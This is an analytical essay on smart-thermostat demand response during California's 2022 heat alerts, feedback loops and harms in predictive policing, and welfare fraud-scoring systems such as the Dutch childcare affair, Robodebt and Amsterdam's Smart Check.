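On August 31, 2022, California's grid operator issued the first of ten consecutive daily Flex Alerts, its public requests to save power. The alerts reached people mainly through social media, websites and messages to subscribers. At 5:48 p.m. on September 6, the state sent an emergency message to 27 million cell phones, asking people to turn off nonessential power "if health allows."

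Anderson and colleagues treated this sequence as a natural experiment. They used records from Ecobee smart thermostats in 5,180 California households that received only the public requests and 3,274 that also took part in automated demand response. The comparison group was 3,706 households in Arizona, Nevada, Oregon and Utah, which received neither. They measured how far California setpoints moved relative to those in the other states, after adjusting for the weather and each household's usual behavior at that hour and day of the week.

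| Effect during alert hours | Before the phone alert | After the phone alert |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint change from the public requests | +0.04°F (not distinguishable from zero) | +0.3°F |
| Further change during an automated event | +0.4°F | +1.1°F |
| Largest reduction in statewide demand | almost 800 MW | more than 1,300 MW |
| Part of that from automated households | up to 60 MW | about 140 MW |

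The ordinary requests raised setpoints by about 0.1°F on the first two days and had no measurable effect after the third. People may have grown used to them or been less willing to sit in a warm house over the Labor Day weekend. The phone alert reversed the decline, and the effect of an automated event roughly tripled. Air conditioners in California also rebounded after the alert, running about two minutes more per hour once the evening's peak had passed.

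Anderson and colleagues attribute the tripling to a fall in overrides. They did not observe people's reasons, and their evidence on overrides comes indirectly from use of the thermostat's "hold" function, which suspends the programmed settings. During events, automated households were 1.5% less likely to use it before the phone alert and 5% less likely afterward. The researchers classed a household as automated if its thermostat had ever received an event, and took the event times from the statewide operator. Some of the increase could therefore have come from more utilities activating their programs on the worst days.

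Even with those doubts, the result suggests that a clear explanation can secure much of the cooperation that a lock would impose, while people who need cooling can still opt out. But Anderson and colleagues warn that the public would probably get used to phone alerts too if the state sent them for every hot evening.

They estimate that the ten days of alerts and events produced a net benefit of $69.8 million. Electricity suppliers gained $5.7 million, households lost $3.5 million in comfort, and avoided outages account for $67.5 million. The researchers calculated the outage figure by valuing each megawatt-hour saved at peak times at $4,300, an estimate of what an outage costs customers. This assumes that each megawatt-hour saved prevented a megawatt-hour of outage. If only half of them did, the net benefit would be about $36 million, and if none did, about $2 million.

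So the estimate stays positive, but its size depends almost entirely on how close California was to blackouts. It includes a price for discomfort, which the operator in the 1,000-household calculation left out, but that price is only an average inferred from how households respond to the cost of electricity.

### When an override is information

Anderson and colleagues describe overrides as "human frictions" that limit what smart technology can achieve. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) use similar language about two randomized trials that began in California in 2012. Of the 1,379 households that volunteered, 689 were offered a free smart thermostat and the rest kept their old one. Installers fitted the device in 73% of the homes offered one.

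Over 18 months of data, the thermostats lowered electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.7%, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas. The results rule out the predicted saving for gas, but the electricity estimate is too imprecise to do the same. The one clear drop in electricity use, about 4%, came on 18 days when the local utility issued an alert.

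To find out why the savings were missing, Brandon and colleagues examined the thermostat records available for 372 households. People had programmed schedules close to the temperatures the US Department of Energy recommends, but they overrode them about 1.7 times a day, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. Households that programmed more temperature changes than the median used about 8% less gas than the control group, in line with what engineers expected. The researchers caution that this comparison does not show cause and effect, because those households may have differed in other ways.

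Brandon and colleagues compare the overrides to patients' failure to take prescribed medicine. That seems too harsh, because these people were overriding their own schedules, not a utility's event, and they paid for the extra energy themselves. A few households in the data turned the heating nearly off every morning and overrode that setting at a different time each afternoon, probably because they left home at a fixed hour and came back at a variable one. No schedule set in advance could have matched their return times, so the override gave the thermostat information it lacked.

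An override is an error if the person would have left the thermostat alone had they understood what was happening. Someone who assumes the air conditioner is broken when the house gets warm may make this error. Other overrides provide information because they reflect something the controller doesn't measure, such as a newborn, an illness, or a top-floor bedroom much hotter than the hallway where the thermostat hangs. A count of overrides includes both kinds. A utility could begin to separate them by checking how hot the house was at the time, whether the customer knew about the event, and whether the household overrides every time.

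Overrides fell after California's phone alert, possibly because some people had been overriding without knowing how serious the situation was. But fewer overrides are not always an improvement, because an alarming message can also persuade people who need cooling to go without it. Anderson and colleagues cite a study finding that Japan's energy-saving campaign after the Fukushima nuclear accident increased temperature-related deaths.

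Xcel's Minnesota terms allow the company to change the conditions for customers with high opt-out rates or remove them from the program. Removed customers regain full control of their thermostats but lose a $25 credit. Removing them also raises the program's participation rate without anyone finding out why they kept opting out. Locking the thermostat reduces overrides to zero, so the utility loses its most direct sign of which households were struggling.

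### Consent once or at every event

If a household can override the thermostat, it consents when it enrolls and again each time it leaves an event running. If the utility can lock the thermostat, the household consents only at enrollment, and that consent has to cover evenings the customer could not foresee. For example, a person may enroll in March and bring home a newborn in July. Anderson and colleagues recommend enrolling new owners of smart thermostats automatically, so even the consent at enrollment would mean only that the owner had not objected. Automatic enrollment is much easier to justify if people can still leave each event.

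The payment is also fixed in advance. The annual credit of $25 comes to about $1.67 per event if spread over 15 events, the number Xcel called in 2020. Cutting demand in a real emergency is worth more than that to the grid. A household that saves 0.4 kilowatts for five hours saves 2 kilowatt-hours. At the value Anderson and colleagues put on outages, that is worth $8.60 if all of it prevents outages. Utilities therefore have room to offer a separate, higher payment for emergencies and lock only the thermostats of customers who accept it, as in the 1,000-household calculation. The operator would then know in advance how large a reduction it could rely on.

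Germany has made control compulsory for some equipment. Since January 2024, rules under section 14a of its Energy Industry Act have let local grid operators temporarily limit newly installed heat pumps, home car chargers, air conditioners and batteries that draw more than 4.2 kilowatts. An operator may do this only when its local network is at risk of overload, and must leave a device at least 4.2 kilowatts. It may not limit the household's other electricity use. In return, the household pays lower network charges, and the operator cannot refuse or delay the connection on the grounds that the network is full.

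A German household that buys such a device can't decline the arrangement or override a limit. But it can still draw 4.2 kilowatts, which adds about 20 kilometers of range to a car every hour and is as much as many home heat pumps ever need. Xcel's customers could stay out of AC Rewards, but once the lock was on, those who had joined couldn't cool their homes below 78 or 79°F for the rest of the event. The compulsory scheme may therefore leave people with more options during an emergency than the voluntary one did, because it guarantees a minimum amount of power.

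A voluntary program can also guarantee a minimum, for example by ending the event in any house that gets too hot. In September 2021, eleven months before the lockout, Guidehouse advised Xcel to consider a temperature threshold for its events.

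## When does predictive policing restrict people rather than prevent crime?

Unlike households in a thermostat program, people don't sign up to be included in a crime forecast. Police departments use two kinds of forecast. Place-based systems score small areas by how likely a crime is to occur there, and police usually respond by sending a patrol. Person-based systems score individuals by how likely they are to commit or be the victim of a crime, and responses range from an offer of help to an arrest.

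The controlled quantity in predictive policing is recorded crime, and police produce part of that record themselves. Burglaries are usually recorded because a victim calls, while drug possession is usually recorded because an officer was there to see it. Patrols can therefore change the share of crime that gets recorded as well as the amount that occurs.

### Oakland's drug records

The best-known place-based system, PredPol, treats crimes like earthquakes, which raise the risk of aftershocks nearby. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, estimate the crime rate at time t in a square about 150 meters across as

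λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's long-run rate, tᵢ is the time of each past crime there, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. The software ranks the squares and gives officers a map of the highest-ranked ones. The formula doesn't include race. According to The Markup (2021), the company said this "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found in other systems.

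But the formula uses recorded crimes. In 2016 researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed Oakland's 2010 drug records into PredPol's published algorithm and compared its forecasts with public health estimates of where drug users lived. Drug use was spread across the city, but arrests were concentrated in a few areas. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that West Oakland and the area near International Boulevard had 200 times as many arrests as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent officers mostly to neighborhoods they already policed heavily, whose residents were disproportionately Black and Latino.

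Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find some additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the forecasts for those places rose further. Lum's organization, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argues in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that this result doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. Even if a department started with representative records, patrolling by forecast would make them unrepresentative.

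The first result depends on the estimates of drug use, which place each drug crime at the user's home. HRDAG considers that reasonable because about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. A more serious limit is that the Oakland simulation ran the algorithm on drug crime data, which its developers avoided in PredPol's field trials. Those trials forecast burglaries and thefts, which victims report.

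### Two districts with almost the same crime rate

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback loop as an urn of colored balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball represents one in district B. Every day the department draws a ball to decide where to send its only officer, then puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that district's color.

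If the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols each receives eventually settles at a random value, so the department never learns that the districts are alike. The odds of different values depend only on how many balls of each color were in the urn at the start. If the rates differ at all, as with the 10% and 11% in Ensign and colleagues' example, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol.

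That result is about unlimited time, while the following example covers ten years. Suppose a department has 100 patrol shifts a month and divides them in proportion to recorded crimes. A shift finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, so B's fair share is 11/21, or about 52%. Both districts start with ten recorded crimes, so each gets 50 shifts in the first month. Officers find 5 crimes in A and 5.5 in B on average, which gives B slightly more of the next month's shifts and so more chances to add to its record. The table shows B's share of patrols if every month goes exactly as expected.

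| Time | Equal records at the start (10 and 10) | More old records in A (15 and 5) | Equal records, with a twelfth discarded each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 year | 54% | 28% | 55% |
| 5 years | 58% | 31% | 65% |
| 10 years | 59% | 33% | 75% |

With equal records, B exceeds its fair share within a year, but after that the urn is so full that new finds barely change its proportions. B would need more than a billion years to reach 90%. The second column is more worrying in practice, because District A still gets two-thirds of the patrols after ten years despite having slightly less crime. It gets them because officers once recorded more crime there.

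Discarding old records gradually erases such a head start, but it also gives each new find more weight. In the last column, B passes 90% after about 22 years. PredPol's trials used only the previous 365 days of records. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn that lost 1% of its balls each day, using estimated drug crime rates of 3.69 and 2.82 a day for two Oakland areas. Within 1,000 days, the simulation was sending essentially every patrol to the first area, although that area had only 56.7% of the estimated drug crime.

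Dividing patrols in proportion to records is also a moderate rule. In the second column, a department that sent every shift to the district with more records would patrol only A from the first day and learn nothing more about B. PredPol's list of top squares is closer to this rule than to proportional division.

### Correcting the record

The number of crimes that officers find depends on both the crime rate and the number of patrols, but the urn model treats it as a measure of the crime rate alone. Ensign and colleagues propose omitting some of these crimes from the forecasting data, with a higher chance of omission for crimes found in districts that the department was more likely to patrol.

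After ten years, the second column has 67 shifts in A and 33 in B. Officers find 6.7 crimes in A and 3.63 in B, which makes A look almost twice as dangerous. The department keeps 33% of the crimes found in A and 67% of those found in B, leaving 2.21 and 2.43. Their ratio is 1 to 1.1, the same as that of the true rates. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to groups they have oversampled.

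Ensign and colleagues also filtered the input to PredPol itself in this way, without changing the software. Its forecasts then fluctuated around the right split, though with a lot of noise. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search harder in one district, the extra crime they find will be mistaken for a higher crime rate.

Reports from residents help because people can call the police from a district that has no patrol. But the crimes officers find still come from wherever the department sent them, so the combined record leans the same way. In the urn model, the lower-crime district's long-run share of patrols is

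x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − Fκ]

F is that district's fair share, and κ is the total reports from both districts divided by the difference between their discovery rates, with each kind of record weighted. If reports and finds count equally, the example has κ = 0.21/0.01 = 21, and B's share settles at 53.6% instead of 52.4%. If reports have only a tenth of the weight, it settles at 62%. Reports can therefore remove most, but not all, of the distortion when they dominate the data.

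Using reported crime to predict hot spots assumes that residents everywhere report crime equally often. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which districts that reported fewer crimes received fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate. Residents of those districts would therefore lose protection.

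### What the alternative would have done

Without PredPol, many departments would patrol from a map of recent crimes, which can create the same feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues compared the two approaches using Baltimore's crime records. For 300 simulated days from January 2019, they assigned officers using PredPol, a density map of the past month's crimes, or a map of at least a year's crimes. Each officer in a neighborhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes.

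PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighborhoods in five settings when the researchers compared shares of patrols, and in six when they compared patrols with crime. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighborhoods in all eight settings, while this happened in six with the one-month map and three with the longer one, so PredPol's advantage might disappear in a longer run.

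PredPol's patrols tended to drift toward Black neighborhoods when the software used records of aggravated assault, but toward White ones in most settings when it used records of all crimes. A claim that such software is biased against a particular group therefore needs checking in each city.

The simulation assumes that the police database lists every crime, that all neighborhoods have the same reporting rate, and that patrols don't deter anyone. It can show where officers would go, but not whether they would prevent crime or restrict residents.

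### What happened in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues directly tested whether predictive policing prevents burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an analyst and the algorithm separately marked 20 squares on a map for each shift. A random draw decided which map the officers received, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. They were told to spend their free time in the marked squares and use whatever tactics they liked.

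In one division, the researchers also tested each method's predictions on days when officers were using the other's map. The algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of the crimes and the analyst's 2.1%. Over all 510 test days, each 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's squares was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrol, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, a 7.4% reduction. The reduction associated with the analysts' maps was less than half as large and was not statistically significant.

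This is evidence that the forecasts are accurate, but the case that using them prevents crime is weaker. The 7.4% figure comes from comparing patrols in the algorithm's squares with no such patrols. The difference between the algorithm's effect and the analysts' is smaller than its margin of error. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) concedes that the data can't establish that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

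Patrol time also wasn't random. Officers visited the squares when they had no calls to answer, so a day with many crimes could leave them less time for patrols. This would make patrols appear to prevent crime even if they had no effect. Five of the seven authors held stock in PredPol, and two had founded it. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) cites another field experiment that found no reduction in property crime when police patrolled blocks predicted to be at high risk.

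Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to compare arrests on the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested did not differ significantly, and total arrests in each division were about the same. Inside the marked squares, though, arrests rose from 33 to 61 in one division, 34 to 57 in another and 102 to 208 in the third.

The algorithm's squares also contained more reported crime. Arrests per crime were about the same as in the analysts' squares in two divisions and lower in the third (8.5% versus 14.9%). That supports the view that officers were simply in busier places. But it shows only that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts, whose own patrol choices may have been biased. The comparison also leaves out stops and searches that didn't end in an arrest, which are far more common.

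### When officers act on a forecast of burglary

A patrol car on a street takes few options away from people who aren't planning a burglary, so deterrence alone passes both parts of the test. The risk comes from what officers do while they wait. The software in Los Angeles forecast three types of property crime, but the arrest figures cover every kind of offense.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, provides evidence of this from an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two types of burglary to PredPol's input, which changed the map squares that officers saw. The software kept calculating squares from the old input in the background, so Jabri could compare squares officers received before the change with similar ones they would have received afterward without it.

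Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 marked squares, and Jabri found no sign that it had moved to neighboring squares. This is stronger evidence of prevention than the Los Angeles trial provides. But racial disparities in arrests also increased, because police arrested fewer white people for serious violent crime and appear to have arrested more Black people for traffic incidents.

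The traffic arrests have little to do with the forecast. A high risk of burglary is a reason for officers to patrol a street, but it doesn't make any particular driver more suspicious. If officers stop more cars because of it, they restrict people who weren't the forecast's declared target, which is what the bystander clause describes. Jabri's evidence on traffic is only suggestive, and it doesn't show that such stops produced the fall in serious crime. A department could test whether they did by telling officers to be visible in the marked squares but to make no more minor stops there than elsewhere.

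### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department began a pilot of its Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people at high risk of gun violence. The first version forecast who would become a homicide *victim*. It counted how often police had arrested a person alongside someone who was later killed, and how often alongside an associate of someone who was later killed.

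Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, evaluated the pilot. The department gave district commanders a list of names but almost no guidance on how to use it. In more than two-thirds of the commanders' presentations that the researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on it. In some meetings, senior officers advised commanders to stop arresting people on the list for minor offenses and find ways to detain them for longer.

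The researchers compared the people on the list with others who had similar risk scores, arrest records and backgrounds. Over the next year:

- Listed people were no less likely to be killed or shot, and the list had no detectable effect on the city's homicide rate.
- They were 39% more likely to have some contact with police.
- They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

The last result is based on nine arrests, compared with five in the matched group, and its uncertainty range is about 1.2 to 6.7. Extra contact with police didn't explain it. Police told the researchers that officers checked the list for possible suspects after a shooting. Some of the arrests may have been correct, and solving more shootings is worthwhile, but officers were treating a forecast that someone might be killed as a reason to suspect that person of shooting someone else.

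Most of the people on the list were also false positives, at least for that year. Only 29 of the 426 were shooting victims or were arrested for a shooting, and the list contained 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims. The developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which is a much better forecast but still wrong about most of them.

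Later versions scored far more people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years received a score, even if the arrest led to no conviction. By July 2018 that was 399,412 people. People who had been shot but never arrested received no score. The scores were also not updated for nearly two and a half years, so staying out of trouble during that time could not lower a person's score.

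All sworn officers could look up the scores, which also appeared in arrest reports from 2015 on. One commander guessed that 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but in the department's data, 16.3% were confirmed gang members.

Police also used the scores to help choose people for "custom notifications", visits meant to warn them of their risk and connect them with social services. Oakland North reports that Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, learned he was on the list when an officer arrived unannounced and warned him against committing further crimes. Under a department order, prosecutors could charge someone more harshly for a later arrest because that person had received a notification.

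That order made the forecast a reason to restrict someone. A high score could lead to a visit, and the visit could lead to a heavier charge, even if the person had never been convicted of anything. If the visit had brought only an offer of a job or counseling, a false positive would have led to nothing worse than an awkward conversation. The department shut the program down in November 2019.

### Pasco County's home visits

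In 2011, the Sheriff's Office in Pasco County, Florida, began to compile lists of people it thought likely to break the law, a program the *Tampa Bay Times* investigated in 2020. The office gave people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. It raised their scores again if they appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or a victim. Analysts then reviewed the results and chose about 100 names.

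Deputies visited these people at home again and again, often without a warrant or evidence of a new crime. The newspaper counted more than 12,500 of these visits in five years. At least one in ten people on the lists was under 18. Deputies went to one 15-year-old's home at least 21 times in about five months.

When people didn't cooperate, deputies looked for other violations. They wrote citations for tall grass and missing house numbers, and one mother faced a $2,500 fine for keeping chickens. A former deputy said the instructions were to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue."

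Here the forecast began to restrict people at the first visit, because being on the list was enough to justify one. (In Xinjiang, a flag from China's policing platform could be enough to detain someone.) Each visit also gave deputies a chance to record something new, which could raise a person's score. This resembles steering, because police activity could make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

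The program meets both clauses of the test. The fines went to parents and other relatives who were not on the list, and a citation for tall grass does nothing to prevent a burglary. An officer who hopes a family will move away is also trying to reduce the county's recorded crime by removing people from the county.

The sheriff credited the program with a fall in burglaries and thefts. The newspaper found that property crime fell by a similar amount in neighboring jurisdictions, which suggests the visits contributed little.

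Four residents sued in federal court in 2021, with the help of the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm. The parties settled in December 2024. The Sheriff's Office admitted violating the plaintiffs' constitutional rights, including their protection against unreasonable searches, and paid them $105,000. It also agreed not to restart the program, which it had already ended. Because the parties settled, the case didn't produce a ruling that would bind other police forces.

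### Law and practice in 2025 and 2026

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

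This requires evidence about an actual crime before software may help to assess a suspect, which puts the limit close to the step that caused the trouble in Chicago and Pasco County. But because of the word "solely", a force could argue that its analysts' judgment or a person's arrest record takes a system outside the ban. The ban also generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, so it wouldn't stop officers from using a burglary forecast as a reason to stop cars.

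The United Kingdom, which the AI Act doesn't bind, is expanding its use of such tools. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used predictive systems, with 32 forecasting crime by place and 11 scoring individuals. In August 2025 the government announced plans for a real-time crime map of England and Wales that would predict where crime is likely, to be ready by 2030. In January 2026 it promised £115 million over three years for AI in policing, including a new national center.

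The United States has no federal law on predictive policing, so states, cities and individual departments decide whether to allow it. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, the California city where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and sells its own patrol-planning software.

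## How did fraud scoring come to govern the lives of benefit claimants?

Unlike a burglary forecast, which sends a patrol car to a street, a fraud score can stop the money a family lives on. The controlled quantity is usually the amount of benefit that a welfare agency records as wrongly paid, whether through honest mistakes or fraud.

### From old investigations to new debts

Rotterdam used a fraud model from 2017 to 2021 to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code from the city, which also disclosed the training data by accident.

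The city started with records of past investigations, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud." The "yes fraud" label also covered unintentional violations. A machine-learning program used these records to build 500 decision trees, which are short chains of questions about a person. Each tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones, and together they gave every recipient a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year.

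Some investigations only checked documents such as bank statements. In others, inspectors visited claimants' homes and reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Even small errors could lead the city to cut or end a person's benefits and demand money back.

Such training records describe the people officials chose to investigate, much as police records describe the places officers patrolled. About half the people in Rotterdam's records had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients the city checked at random. Only 52 people in the records were under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880. Age still affected the score more than any other factor, and young people scored highest.

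### Why most flagged claimants have done nothing wrong

Suppose an agency pays 10,000 claimants and overpays 300 of them. Its model flags 60% of the overpaid claimants and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It therefore flags 180 people correctly and 970 wrongly. Only 16% of the 1,150 people it flags were overpaid, and it misses the other 120 overpaid claimants.

If b is the share of claimants who are overpaid, c the share of those the model catches, and w the share of everyone else it wrongly flags, then the proportion of flags that are correct is

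bc / (bc + (1 − b)w)

When b is small, the correctly paid claimants are so numerous that even a low error rate among them produces most of the flags. The same model looks very different in other populations of 10,000:

| Share of people overpaid | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Proportion of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 180 | 970 | 16% |
| 21% | 1,260 | 790 | 61% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 500 | 86% |

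If an agency tests its model on past investigations, half of which found something, it will see results like those in the last row. If it then scores all its claimants, its results may be closer to those in the first row.

The harm to the 970 depends on what the agency does next. If it asks each of them for one document, they each lose about an hour. If it suspends payments of €1,000 a month for three months while it investigates, it withholds €2.9 million from people who were entitled to all the money.

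### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government reimburses part of what parents spend on daycare, from a third for those with high incomes to as much as 96% for those with low ones. It pays in advance and calculates the final entitlement afterward, so some parents always have to return money. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, adopted a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate.

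Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that when a parent received a high score, the authority immediately suspended their payments. A civil servant then reviewed the file without access to the information behind the score. Parents had to supply more evidence of their entitlement, but when they asked what was missing, officials often refused to tell them. Applicants without Dutch citizenship scored higher because the model used citizenship as a risk factor.

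A missing signature on the daycare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share, was enough for the authority to reclaim the entire benefit. Suppose two families each spend €12,000 a year on daycare and underpay their own share by €100. The poorer family has received 96% of the total, or €11,520, and the richer one a third, or €4,000. Repaying the full benefit would cost the poorer family almost three times as much for the same mistake.

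If the authority had labeled a parent a fraudster and wanted back more than €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent could not repay in installments. The authority used this threshold to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. The rule reduced the variety of cases the authority had to consider by treating different cases as the same.

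Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports on a couple whom the authority ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the wife earned. As they fell behind, penalties raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Across all affected families, courts removed 3,104 children, but that figure doesn't show how many removals the debts caused.

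The model was meant to find inaccurate applications, but the tax authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new fraud detection methods. Money taken from innocent parents counted toward this target. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) concluded that such "business cases" encouraged agencies to look for fraud even where there was none. It also found that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes, and that the administrative courts knew about the devastating results but failed to protect people.

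It is unclear how much of the harm began with the model. The government had been making enforcement harsher since 2011, two years before the model existed, and officials also selected parents in other ways. A more accurate model would have sent fewer blameless parents into this process, but a parent with one missing signature could still have had to repay a year's benefits. Both clauses of the test apply, because many of these parents had committed no fraud and the government could have recovered a small shortfall without reclaiming the whole year's benefits.

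*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) cites an estimate that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 recipients as deliberate frauds. The authority also kept a separate list of fraud signals that covered much more than childcare benefits. According to GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the list included more than 270,000 people, some of them minors, and was often wrong.

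The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, but compensation is still unfinished. One foundation that handles claims for additional damages completes about 300 a month, and Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that it would need to complete at least 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027, the government's target. On November 25, 2026, a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), the members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti ask the government to respond.

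### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed far more people without using a risk score. Centrelink, the country's welfare agency, compared the income recipients had reported with the income employers had reported to the tax office, and used differences between the two in place of a score.

The comparison had a basic flaw because benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. From 2016, when the scheme began to run at full scale, Centrelink asked recipients to explain any difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't document their earnings, it spread the annual total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

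Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400. A student has no income for 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$6,500, then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. The system averages the annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, each of the 13 payments should have been A$300 lower, so the system calculates a debt of A$3,900 even though the student owes nothing.

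Averaging replaces a person's actual incomes with their mean, which assumes that their income did not vary. This is accurate for someone with a steady salary, but people who need benefits for part of a year usually have incomes that rise and fall.

Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes including payslips that were several years old. A government normally has to prove that a debt exists, but Robodebt treated the debt as real until the recipient disproved it.

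The government designed the scheme to recover overpayments with as little staff time as possible, and in its 2015 budget it expected to save more than A$1 billion. People spent hours searching for payslips and paid debts that did not exist. The calculation left out these burdens because they fell on people outside the agency, as with the thermostat locks in the 1,000-household example.

In November 2019 Australia's Federal Court declared that a debt based on averaging was invalid. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and had collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal." In September 2025 the government agreed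 to pay victims a further A$475 million.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its Smart Check model in 2019, with the childcare affair as a warning. The city said it wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Smart Check screened applications before the city paid anything, so an error found then would not leave the applicant with months of benefits to repay.

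The model used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality, age and postal code. A score above 0.56 marked an application as worth investigating but did not by itself stop a payment. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check whether the flag made sense, a second would investigate, and a third would make the decision.

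The city also had to decide what would count as fair. This was difficult because its first model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants by one measure and against Dutch applicants by another. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. But among the applicants it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch.

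Both results are possible because a larger share of the non-Dutch applications in the data were labeled as worth investigating, about 60% compared with 47%. When groups differ like this, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. Amsterdam chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had been worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the rest, it did the reverse. It also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do.

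| Who or what chose the applications | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Gender wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, tested on earlier applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Corrected model, live pilot in 2023 | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

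The correction reduced nationality bias on earlier applications but widened a gap the city had not examined, between parents and people without children. In the pilot, the nationality bias returned in the opposite direction and resembled the caseworkers' bias. Nobody has fully explained the reversal, though chance may account for part of it because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications.

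The pilot also failed on its main aim. Smart Check flagged more applicants than caseworkers did and was about as likely to be right, although internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low. More than half the cases in the training data were worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the model had the same problem as the one in the 10,000-claimant example. A higher threshold could have produced fewer flags but would not necessarily have removed the bias.

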